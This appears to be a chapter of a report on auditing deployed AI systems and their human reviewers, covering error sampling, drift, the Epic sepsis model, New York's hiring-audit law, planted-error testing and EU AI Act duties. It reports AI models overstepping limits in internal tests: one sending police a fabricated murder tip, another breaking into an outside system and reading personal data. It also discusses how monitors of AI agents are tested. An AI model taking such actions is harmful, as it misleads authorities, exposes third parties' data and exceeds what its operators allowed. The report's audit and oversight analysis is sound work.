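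The office can count the errors by comparing the two sets of decisions, and may find from the logs what those errors have in common, such as irregular earnings. It can then fix the cause. It also has to correct the individual decisions, but a sample finds few of them. A sample of 300 covers 3% of the month's claims, so it should contain about 6 of the 200 wrong outputs, and caseworkers will already have corrected three or four of those. The audit leads directly to two or three reversals and leaves about 78 wrong decisions uncorrected. To find the rest, the office has to search its records for claims affected by the same cause.

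### What a sample of 300 can reveal

At the office's normal error rate of 2%, a sample of 300 outputs should contain about 6 errors. If the rate rose to 6%, the sample should contain about 18. The actual number varies by chance, so the office has to decide how many errors will trigger an investigation. Suppose it chooses 12, midway between the two.

If each output has a probability *p* of being wrong, the chance of finding exactly *k* errors in a sample of *n* is

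C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Adding up the chances of 12 or more errors when *p* is 2% gives 1.9%. This is the chance of a false alarm, in which the office investigates although nothing has changed. Adding up the chances of 11 or fewer when *p* is 6% gives 5.0%. This is the chance that the office does nothing although the error rate has tripled.

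| Office investigates at | False alarm (rate still 2%) | Missed rise to 4% | Missed rise to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 errors | 8.2% | 24% | 1.3% |
| 12 errors | 1.9% | 46% | 5.0% |
| 14 errors | 0.3% | 68% | 13% |

With monthly samples and the alarm set at 12, the office should expect a false alarm about once in four years. That seems tolerable, but the alarm would miss a doubling of the error rate nearly half the time in any one month, and about one such doubling in ten would go unnoticed for three months running. Setting the alarm at 10 would catch more of them but lead to roughly one needless investigation a year.

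Small increases in the error rate are hard to detect at any setting. To distinguish a 3% error rate from 2% as reliably as a sample of 300 claims distinguishes 6% from 2%, the office would have to audit roughly 3,200 claims a month. If each claim took an hour to decide again, the audit would take longer than the 2,500 hours needed for a proper live review of every claim. An audit on a realistic budget can therefore detect a serious deterioration, but the office could make 100 extra errors a month for a long time without knowing.

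A sample with no errors is also easy to misread. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in 300 outputs is (1 − *p*)^300. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so a clean sample is evidence against higher rates, but lower rates remain plausible. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval at about 3/*n* after *n* cases without an error. The benefits office could find no errors in its sample and still have about 100 wrong outputs a month.

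The uncertainty is far greater for small groups of claimants. Suppose that 3% of claims come from people who receive a particular disability allowance. A random sample of 300 would include about nine of them. If the system got a fifth of this group's claims wrong, ten times its usual rate, there would still be a 13% chance that all nine decisions were correct. The rule of three is too rough for so few cases, but the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 28% for the group's error rate. A report of "no errors found among disability claimants" would therefore be accurate but provide very little evidence that the system handles their claims correctly.

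To fix this, the office could sample the group more heavily, taking 100 claims from it and 200 from everyone else, then weight the results by each group's real share of claims. If the auditor found 10 errors in the first set and 4 in the second, the raw error rate would be 14 out of 300, or 4.7%. Since the group makes up 3% of claims, the weighted rate is 3% × 10% + 97% × 2%, or about 2.2%. That overall rate looks normal even though the group's own error rate of 10% is clearly abnormal.

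### Drift between audits

Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as an ongoing process in which people compare a system's behaviour with benchmarks such as performance thresholds set in advance, legal standards or professional norms. GAO uses "monitoring" to mean checking on other controls. Continuous monitoring relies on figures available immediately, such as the share of claims refused, the average stated confidence or the mix of incoming claims. A periodic audit is slower because somebody has to establish the right answers.

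Monitoring can detect some kinds of drift before an audit does. In the invented office, the system errs on 12% of claims with irregular earnings and on just under 1% of the rest. If claims with irregular earnings rose from 1,000 a month to 2,000 and the total stayed the same, monthly errors would rise from 200 to about 311, although nobody had changed the model. Counting incoming claims by type would reveal the shift within weeks.

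When a new rule on housing costs changes the right answer, every chart stays flat because the same kinds of people apply and the system makes the same recommendations with the same confidence. Only someone who decides claims under the new rule will notice the change. Monitoring can help an office decide when to bring an audit forward, but a month without changes on the charts doesn't justify skipping one.

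Drift does more damage the longer it lasts. If the error rate jumped from 2% to 6% and caseworkers still caught 60% of the errors, the office would make 160 extra wrong decisions a month. With annual audits, the jump would come on average six months before the next audit, so the office would make about 960 extra wrong decisions by then. With monthly samples, it would make just under 90, even allowing for the occasional missed alarm. Both figures exclude the time needed to complete the audit and make the repair.

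The system may also change after the audit. A vendor can update a model overnight, so last month's result may describe a version the office no longer uses. The office can detect the change by logging the version, then rerun a fixed set of old claims with known answers before relying on the update. Agents that store memories are harder to audit. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that something an agent stores in one session can affect its behaviour long afterwards, so risk can build up in ways that a test at a single moment would miss. They support this with illustrative diagrams rather than measurements, but if they are right, an agent's behaviour can change while its version number stays the same.

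### Right answers that nobody has

A bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so its records contain no direct evidence of wrongful refusals. A model could have an excellent record on the loans it approved and still have turned away thousands of reliable borrowers.

Benefits offices that check only payments similarly miss wrongful refusals. If the system recommends 7,000 awards and 3,000 refusals, and 60 of the awards and 140 of the refusals are wrong, an audit of awards would find an error rate of 0.9%, while the rate among refusals is 4.7%. Appeals reveal only some of these errors. The office can properly investigate a random sample of refused claims, whereas a bank would have to lend to some applicants it expected to default, or else estimate whether they would have repaid.

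An auditor who reads the system's recommendation before working out the right answer is exposed to the same automation bias as a caseworker. Suppose such auditors recognise only 60% of the errors in their sample. A true error rate of 6% would then appear to be 3.6%, and the chance of finding the 12 errors that trigger the alarm would fall from 95% to about 40%. The audit would miss a tripling of the error rate more often than it detected one. Using a second AI model to check the first would be cheaper than using human auditors, but it would miss errors that both models make, such as misreading payslips in the same way.

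An AI system can change the outcome that an auditor later uses to judge it. For example, some hospital software predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. A common definition counts a patient as a possible case when a doctor orders a culture and antibiotics. An alert from the software may prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the alert look correct.

### The Epic sepsis model

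The American company Epic Systems released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. It is probably the best-documented case of a deployed AI system that performed below its supplier's figures, and outside researchers produced most of the evidence.

Studies of Epic's sepsis model generally measured its performance by AUC, which shows how well the scores separate patients with sepsis from those without. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies covering 922,754 cases and got 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Results also differed greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical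 Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in earlier validations, so at least one test found the model slightly worse than chance while another matched the top of Epic's range.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons. One is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors usually prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model could appear accurate when its predictions only reflected that suspicion. Two others are that Epic tested the model using sepsis labels that did not match clinical definitions, and that the model did not transfer well between hospitals. Wong and colleagues add that health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients.

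Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. Wong and colleagues tested it in four health systems on 227,091 hospital visits. The new version produced the live alerts while the old one ran silently, so the researchers could compare them on the same patients. The new version did better at every site and on every measure. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

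To compare sites, the researchers set the alert threshold in each so that the model flagged 60% of sepsis patients in advance.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Score needed to flag 60% | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
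| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The sepsis model had an AUC above 0.8 at all four sites, so a hospital that defined success that way would be satisfied with any of these results. Nurses at Michigan might still be dissatisfied, because seven out of eight patients flagged there did not have sepsis. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but not the most reliable alerts, partly because sepsis was rarest there. The alert thresholds differ so much between sites that Michigan would have missed far more cases if it had used Emory's. The only way to know whether the model will work in a fifth hospital is to test it there.

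The proportion of alerts that are correct depends on how they are counted. If each patient is counted once, staff would have to examine between four and eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. If each score is counted separately, and is correct only when sepsis follows within four hours, they would have to respond to between 24 and 69 alerts to find one. The first figure suits a hospital that silences repeat alerts, while the second is closer to the experience of a nurse who keeps receiving them. The table also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count available by then, because Epic advises ignoring scores from that hour without one. At Michigan, these patients accounted for 30% of all sepsis cases.

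The definition of sepsis also matters. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. They judged the same scores by three established definitions, one used by researchers, one by hospital quality inspectors and one by public health agencies.

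| Definition used mainly for | Visits with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

A hospital that did not choose a definition beforehand could truthfully report any of the three results, and a vendor could choose the most flattering one. The choice of patients also changes the result. About two thirds of the visits were by people the emergency department sent home, and very few of them had sepsis. Among admitted patients, for whom a warning is most useful, the AUC under the research definition was 0.75, compared with 0.89 across all visits.

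In other respects the Massachusetts test is a good model for deployers. The hospitals trained the system on their own data, then ran it for over five months without showing anyone the scores, so no alert could influence a diagnosis. Dutta and colleagues kept the model unchanged throughout, calculated its performance for each week and found no drift. They also checked their automated labels against 35 randomly chosen patient records. This check was sensible but small. Even if all 35 had agreed, the labels could still be wrong in about 8% of cases. Wong and colleagues tested a live system, so they could not rule out as directly that alerts affected diagnoses, but they report that sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years at every site.

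Both teams could measure how often the model was right without seeing inside it, because the hospitals held the scores and the patients' records. Access to the model's workings matters more when an auditor wants to know why a system fails. Epic makes details of the model's development available to its customers, according to Dutta and colleagues, but Wong and colleagues obtained the company's own test results for the new version in an online meeting. A deployer can't count a system's errors if the vendor stores the outputs and won't release them, so the contract should guarantee the deployer access to those outputs.

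Organisations have been slow to replace the first version despite this evidence. In August 2025, nearly three years after the second version came out, Epic told the researchers that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it for live predictions. More than 100 organisations were still using the first. Switching takes work. The Massachusetts hospitals, for example, had to map their records to the model's inputs and train it on about 250,000 past visits. Some hospitals may have got acceptable results from the old version. But Wong and colleagues found that only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, and an organisation that keeps it should at least know the percentage for its own patients.

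### Paperwork and results in New York

An organisation can audit a system without learning whether it works. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers who rely heavily on automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, or how it scores them, and compares the groups using "impact ratios". If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.75.

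This audit measures only one kind of result. A tool that picked candidates at random would get ratios close to 1, and so look fair, but it would be useless to the employer and to well-qualified applicants. To learn whether the tool chooses suitable people, the employer would need a different audit, and, like the bank, it would not know how the rejected candidates would have done.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was supposed to check that employers complied. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department examined 32 published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17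 potential problems in the same 32.

Some of those 17 might not survive a legal challenge, but the gap is too wide to be explained by borderline cases. The Comptroller's method is also useful as an example, because it repeated the department's work instead of asking whether the work had been done. The department had 32 reviews on record. According to the Comptroller, however, it neither used its workbook for conducting reviews nor consulted the city's technology office when judging possible violations, though both were available.

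The department relied largely on complaints to find offenders, so the Comptroller's staff tested that channel too, by calling the city's hotline with questions about hiring tools. The hotline misrouted 75% of the calls, so they never reached the department. A lack of complaints was therefore no evidence that employers were obeying the law. Applicants may also not know that a tool wrongly rejected them, so complaints would have been weak evidence even if the hotline had worked.

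The department agreed to most of the recommendations. It promised written procedures, staff training and better routing of complaints. It also promised to go beyond reading documents by holding interviews and seeing the tools demonstrated where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a larger budget, more staff and greater technical capacity, and that its new commissioner has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. Somebody would need to repeat the department's reviews again to establish whether they now find the kinds of problems the Comptroller's staff found.

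Before public bodies can audit their AI systems, they need to know which ones they have, and they have trouble doing this. New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to an article in City & State (2026). The city's technology office replied that its March 2026 report had documented a record number of them. A longer list helps, but it doesn't show how many tools are still missing, and auditors can't sample the outputs of a system they don't know about. At state level, Government Technology reports that an audit covering January 2019 to November 2024 found that safeguards had not kept pace with the use of AI. State agencies were using AI to monitor prisoners' telephone calls and detect fraudulent applications for driving licences, among other things. The audit examined guidance and oversight, so it doesn't show how often the monitoring software makes mistakes.

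### From the event to its discovery

A detective control has to find a problem in time to correct it, but organisations seldom publish the dates outsiders would need to judge whether it did. The AI company Anthropic and the Philadelphia police published such dates in October 2026. The case comes from one of Anthropic's own tests of its Claude models rather than a customer's use of them, but any deployer with more logs than it can read would recognise the difficulties.

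On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false tip about an unsolved murder through a public website. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic discovered this on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7, nine days after that. The police system had flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached the unit that vets information for investigators, but the department called the delay unacceptable. With the same 72-day delay in discovery, the benefits office would send out about 190 wrong decisions.

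Claude was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent fabricated evidence to the police. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, its instructions ruled out steps such as logging in or sharing personal information, but did not prohibit submitting forms. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that Claude was producing sample content rather than trying to deceive anyone. An auditor who compared Claude's actions with its written instructions might have found no violation, because the instructions left out the obvious expectation that a test should not send fabricated evidence to the police. Anthropic says that many of the cases in its October report began with unclear or impossible tasks.

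Anthropic had a record of what its models did and was already searching part of it. It began reviewing transcripts on July 23, five days after the false tip, according to its statement about earlier incidents in which models had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests. The earliest of those incidents had happened in April, about three months before the review began. The review covered cybersecurity tests, which probably explains why it did not turn up the message to the police.

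It also missed an incident of the kind it was looking for. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* explains that the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out a separate batch. That batch included a case from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside organisation's system and read somebody's personal information. Anthropic found the batch in August, at least six months after the incident, while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation investigating the incidents. The calculations for a sample of 300 are valid only if every output had a chance of selection, and those in the missing batch had none. Preparing evidence for an outsider exposed the gap, which is a practical argument for outside audits, whatever their statistical merits.

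Anthropic's later searches were much larger, as The Next Web's headline *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* indicates. People can't read that many transcripts, so software has to select the suspicious ones, and somebody has to test how much it misses. Checking a random sample of the transcripts it passed as harmless would provide an estimate, but these events are so rare that a sample of 100,000 could contain none while more than 14,000 remained among the 481 million.

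Anthropic stopped the automated test that had produced the fake murder tip and added a validation step for future tests, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its security and monitoring measures reliably catch such behaviour. Search Engine Journal reports that when Anthropic tested new measures to detect and block this behaviour, they stopped all the reported cases. Anthropic already knew about those cases, however, so the test provides little evidence of how many unfamiliar ones the measures would catch.

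## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

An office can audit its reviewers as well as its AI system, because training and live review are also controls that can fail without anyone noticing. The invented benefits office is assumed throughout to have reviewers who catch 60% of errors, but a real office would have to measure its own catch rate. The records it is most likely to keep, such as training certificates and approval logs, do not include that rate.

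### Design, implementation and operation

Auditors distinguish a control's design, implementation and operating effectiveness. Under the PCAOB standard, the design is effective if the control would prevent or detect errors when people with the necessary authority and competence operate it as prescribed. A control is implemented once the organisation has put it in place. It operates effectively if it works in practice as designed and the people who perform it have the necessary authority and competence.

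An article on Mondaq about AI governance uses these distinctions to examine a common promise in policies and contracts that humans will review AI outputs. The promise does not specify who the reviewer is, what they see, how long they have, or whether they can reject an output without penalty.

Suppose the benefits office's policy is "AI outputs are reviewed by a person". If caseworkers see only the system's own summary of the payslips, the design is ineffective, however capable they are. The office could fix the design by giving them the original documents and enough time to read them. The new design would be implemented once the office had hired enough caseworkers, trained them and given them access to the files. The office still wouldn't know whether they open the files, or notice errors when they do.

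Training completion records therefore show that caseworkers took a course, not that they catch more errors. An approval log is not much better evidence. As the Mondaq article points out, it can show that somebody approved an output without showing what information they had or whether they evaluated it independently.

The PCAOB ranks auditors' methods by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are asking people, observing them, inspecting documents and performing the control again. Asking is never sufficient alone, and it would be especially weak for testing reviewers of AI decisions, because people often overrate how well they work with AI.

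### What planted errors measure

A planted error is an output that the office knows is wrong and inserts into a reviewer's work to see whether they catch it. It measures what reviewers do in their ordinary work, unlike the wrong outputs used for teaching in practice sessions.

If a caseworker catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%. With a true rate of 36%, the caseworker would catch 12 or more only about 2.5% of the time. With a true rate of 81%, they would catch 12 or fewer about 2.5% of the time. If the whole office caught 81% of errors, it would send out 38 wrong decisions a month. If it caught 36%, it would send out 128.

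A manager could not conclude much from a colleague's score of 16 out of 20 either. If two caseworkers both catch 70% of errors on average, their scores will differ by four or more in over a fifth of such comparisons. If the office pooled its results and caseworkers had caught 120 of 200 planted errors, the interval would narrow to about 53% to 67%, provided that the errors were similarly difficult and the caseworkers similarly good.

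The PCAOB notes that showing a control is failing takes less evidence than showing that it works. Suppose the office requires a catch rate of 90%. A caseworker who met that standard would miss three or more of five planted errors less than 1% of the time, so three misses suggest a problem. But catching all five is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 48%.

The result also depends on where the office plants the errors. Suppose caseworkers see only low-confidence claims, which include 40% of the system's errors. If they catch 60% of the errors they see, they catch 24% of all errors. Planting errors in their queue would measure the 60%, while planting them before the system sorts the claims would measure the 24%.

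*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) recommends planting flaws across all of the work that AI agents do inside the leading AI companies, then counting how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review only about 50. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, report that companies have begun to test their monitors this way, but that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers. Regulators in other fields already require such tests. American clinical laboratories, for example, must process samples whose results are known but not disclosed to them, alongside samples from real patients.

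### Fictional weapons in airport screening

Officers who inspect X-ray images of cabin baggage seldom see a real bomb or gun. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that adds a stored image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's belongings. The software records whether the officer detects the weapon and gives the officer feedback. The hit rate, the share of these added weapons that officers detect, corresponds to a catch rate.

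*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports a hit rate of 88% at a European airport. The researchers asked 51 officers to rate 600 of the airport's projected images. The officers judged 34% unrealistic, mainly because the weapon seemed to pass through another object, lay at an odd angle or was somewhere no attacker would hide it. They judged 65% of the images with loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8% of those with a bag.

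Riz à Porta and colleagues think the hit rate probably overstates how many real weapons officers would find, because unrealistic images should be easier to spot. Even if officers had caught every unrealistic image, they must have caught about 82% of the others to reach 88% overall, so this fault inflates the rate by at most about six percentage points. Real weapons could still be harder to find than the realistic images, for reasons that officers cannot see. The hit rate is more reliable for comparing officers, since those who do better on projected weapons also do better in a certification test.

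### Reliance drills

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar test for organisations that use AI. In a reliance drill, an investigator deliberately worsens the AI's advice and observes whether the user follows it. Before the drill, the investigator decides what kind of mistake to introduce and assesses the risk. Afterwards, they check for accidental harm and help users who relied on the AI too much.

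In the main example, doctors use AI to draft emails to patients, and about one draft in a thousand contains a small medical mistake. If a doctor tries to send one of these drafts, the software blocks the email and the doctor learns of the mistake immediately.

That rate is low enough not to disrupt anyone's work, but too low to measure one person's catch rate. If the benefits office had ten caseworkers, each handling 1,000 claims a month, each would see one planted error a month and take 20 months to see 20. Planting 20 a month for each caseworker would produce an estimate much sooner, but it would raise the share of wrong outputs in their work from 2% to almost 4%. People miss more errors when errors are rare, so caseworkers might catch a larger share of errors during the test than they normally would. Planting errors at a low rate and pooling the results across caseworkers seems the better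 compromise.

Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would solve better alone. A caseworker who accepts a wrong calculation because they don't know the housing rules has missed the error, but is not over-reliant in this sense. They need to learn the rules, and telling them to trust the system less would not help. To find out whether a caseworker is over-reliant or doesn't know the rules, the office could later give them the same kind of claim without a recommendation.

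The proposal includes a randomised trial with about 150 medical students to test whether one or two drills reduce over-reliance without making people reject good advice. Hunter and colleagues report no results from such a trial.

### Recent trials with AI

Researchers have planted errors in AI work, mostly in laboratories. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they found and fixed the defect in 28 of these 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

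Results varied widely around the average. Participants fixed 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another, so the choice of planted errors can largely determine the result. Skill also mattered, as beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%.

The experts in *EduPanel*, who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, disagreed with 44% of the planted errors. They caught undeserved praise more often (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%). They also disagreed with 10% of the AI's correct ratings, which a test containing only planted errors would not have revealed. At the same rates, the benefits office's caseworkers would query 88 of the 200 wrong recommendations each month and 980 correct ones.

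Planted errors can also test an AI that reviews other work. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. Together they found 93. In the seven cases they all missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system that objected to every sentence could have had a perfect score.

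*Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows that the catch rate can depend heavily on effort. An AI reviewer checked AI-written drafts that each contained one wrong figure. It caught none of the errors when it could not look anything up, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. People's catch rates probably depend on effort too, though less neatly. An office that gives caseworkers extra time during a test will learn what its review could achieve, which is closer to testing the review's design than its operation.

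### What the override rate can show

The override rate is the share of all outputs that reviewers change. It is very easy to calculate, but very different situations can produce the same rate. In each row of this table, caseworkers override 120 of the month's 10,000 recommendations, or 1.2%.

| Situation | Wrong outputs | Errors corrected | Wrongful overrides | Wrong decisions sent out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
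| Better system, perfect reviewers | 120 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| The office as described so far | 200 | 120 | 0 | 80 |
| Same system, poor judgement | 200 | 20 | 100 | 280 |
| Worse system, inattentive reviewers | 600 | 120 | 0 | 480 |

A very low override rate is just as ambiguous. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that when reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, the model may be good or the review may be a formality. A target for overrides would not help, because caseworkers could meet it by changing correct recommendations.

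The override rate is more useful once an audit has established how often the system is wrong. If 2% of outputs are wrong and caseworkers change only 0.5%, they catch at most a quarter of the errors, and fewer if some overrides are wrong. A high override rate does not show that caseworkers catch most errors, because many of the overrides may be wrong.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests tracking whether reviewers disagree less over time, or spend less time on each review while approving just as much. Either change could mean that reviewers are paying less attention, but a better model could also cause it. In the coding study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. A sudden fall in reviewing time is a good reason to test reviewers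 with planted errors.

### Deciding cases again

An official who audits the system by deciding a sample of claims again can also distinguish caseworkers' missed errors from their wrongful overrides, provided that the official has not seen the caseworkers' decisions. If the official agrees with the caseworker but not the system, the caseworker probably caught an error. If the official agrees with the system but not the caseworker, the override was probably wrong. If the caseworker and the system agree with each other but not with the official, the caseworker probably missed an error. The office should draw the sample after the caseworkers have finished, so that they cannot take more care over the claims in it.

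How well this works depends on which claims the official examines. Suppose that each month caseworkers correct 120 errors, miss 80 and wrongly override 49 correct recommendations. The official can decide all 169 overridden claims again and learn that 29% of the overrides were wrong. The missed errors are much harder to count because they are among the 9,831 claims on which caseworkers accepted the recommendation. A random sample of 500 of these claims would contain about four missed errors. If the official found four, the total number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 21 to 200, and the catch rate anywhere from under 40% to about 85%.

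Deciding claims again therefore measures wrongful overrides well, but it takes a long time to measure the catch rate if the system seldom errs. Planting errors provides evidence about the catch rate much faster, but none about wrongful overrides. An office that can do only a little testing might plant a few errors each month and have someone decide the overridden claims again. The sample of accepted claims is still worth building up over a year, because only that sample shows how many of the system's own errors caseworkers miss.

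### Does testing keep reviewers alert?

Testing measures how many wrong decisions get past reviewers, and it also prevents some if it makes reviewers catch more of the system's own errors. Airports use threat image projection partly for this purpose. Riz à Porta and colleagues explain that it shows officers weapons more often and gives them feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get. Both should help, but their study did not compare officers working with projection to officers working without it.

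In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their solutions had really performed. Every participant received this feedback, so practice, rather than the feedback, might explain some or all of the improvement.

Any extra alertness may also fade quickly. Some of the agent's other errors made the automatic checks fail visibly. When a hidden defect came in the next task, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. Those 11 cases involved six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect is real, a planted error once a month would do little to keep a caseworker alert on other days. For now, an office has better reasons to use planted errors to measure reviewers' performance than to keep them alert.

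### Objections to planting errors

A planted error could become a real decision. Software can prevent this by holding back the result, as in the email example, and the office could use copies of closed claims so that no claimant is waiting for an answer. Someone other than the caseworker should confirm that no planted errors remain in the system. This is harder with an AI agent, which may already have acted on a planted error by changing a file or sending a letter. Hunter and colleagues would let some doctors suspend drills when the risk is too high. Where acting on a planted error could be catastrophic, as in nuclear command, they would run drills only in a separate training environment, although this makes the drills less realistic.

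Caseworkers may recognise copies of closed claims by their dates or because they remember the claimant. Pistillo and colleagues note that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so planted errors plausibly make reviewers look better than they are. Caseworkers could even learn to look for signs that a claim was planted instead of looking for errors. The office can update the dates, ask caseworkers afterwards which claims they suspected, and vary the timing, much as the PCAOB tells auditors to make their tests unpredictable from year to year. It doesn't have to hide the programme, since airport officers know that some of the weapons are fictional.

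Making planted errors resemble the system's own is harder. *EduPanel* altered 34 ratings but had to discard eight as invalid tests. Hunter and colleagues suggest instructing a language model to give a false but convincing answer. This is quick, but the answer may be more or less persuasive than an accidental mistake. The office's record of past errors is probably the best source, though it includes only the errors that somebody found.

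The measured catch rate also depends on the mix of planted errors. Suppose caseworkers catch 90% of wrong dates and 30% of overlooked allowances. If the office plants equal numbers of each, it will measure a catch rate of 60%, but the true rate is 42% if overlooked allowances make up 80% of the system's real errors. Reporting the catch rate for each kind of error separately avoids this mistake and shows which kind caseworkers need help with.

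Finally, staff may see the tests as traps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* acknowledges that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the data to judge performance. It also cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people treat it as a target. A caseworker who fears a bad score might reject more recommendations. Hunter and colleagues also worry about morale and add that users might avoid the tests by using AI tools that their employer does not monitor.

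Individual scores are too uncertain to justify punishment. Suppose the office disciplined anyone who caught fewer than 12 of 20 planted errors. A caseworker with a true catch rate of 60% would fail about 40% of the time, while one with a true rate of 50% would pass about a quarter of the time. Airports do act on individual results, but under EU rules an officer who fails gets remedial training and another test before returning to screening. For AI reviewers, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests a break, a change of task or retraining after a missed error, and Hunter and colleagues would begin with a simple warning and a conversation about what went wrong. If most caseworkers miss the same planted error, the office should check its procedure first, because it may not give them the document they need to catch the error.

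## What laws and standards ask of organisations

Laws and standards typically require organisations to train their staff, give someone the power to overrule the system and monitor how it performs. Some also require a check by a person who did not build or run the system. Few specify how well these measures must work, and most do not require organisations to measure how many errors their reviewers catch.

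### The EU AI Act in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It applies in stages and will take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Its most detailed duties concern high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and public services. If the invented benefits office were in the EU, its system would normally count as high-risk.

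These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that entered into force on July 27, postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were both behind schedule. It adds that the new dates are fixed, even if the standards are delayed further.

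| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Measures to support staff's AI literacy | Since February 2025, with new wording since July 2026 |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | A design that people can oversee effectively, while remaining aware of automation bias | December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and benefits; August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
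| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Competent, trained overseers with authority and support; monitoring of the system in use | The same dates |
| 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Collection and analysis of performance data after the system is on the market | In practice, probably the same dates |

Article 72 is not in the sections that the EU postponed. But one of those sections defines which systems are high-risk, so the article will probably have little effect until that section applies.

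Until July, Article 4 of the EU AI Act required organisations to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" (SpringLex, *Article 4 AI literacy*). They must now take measures to support the development of that literacy. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the European Commission had first proposed dropping the duty. KI-Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomes the compromise and notes that employers need not guarantee that each person reaches a certain level.

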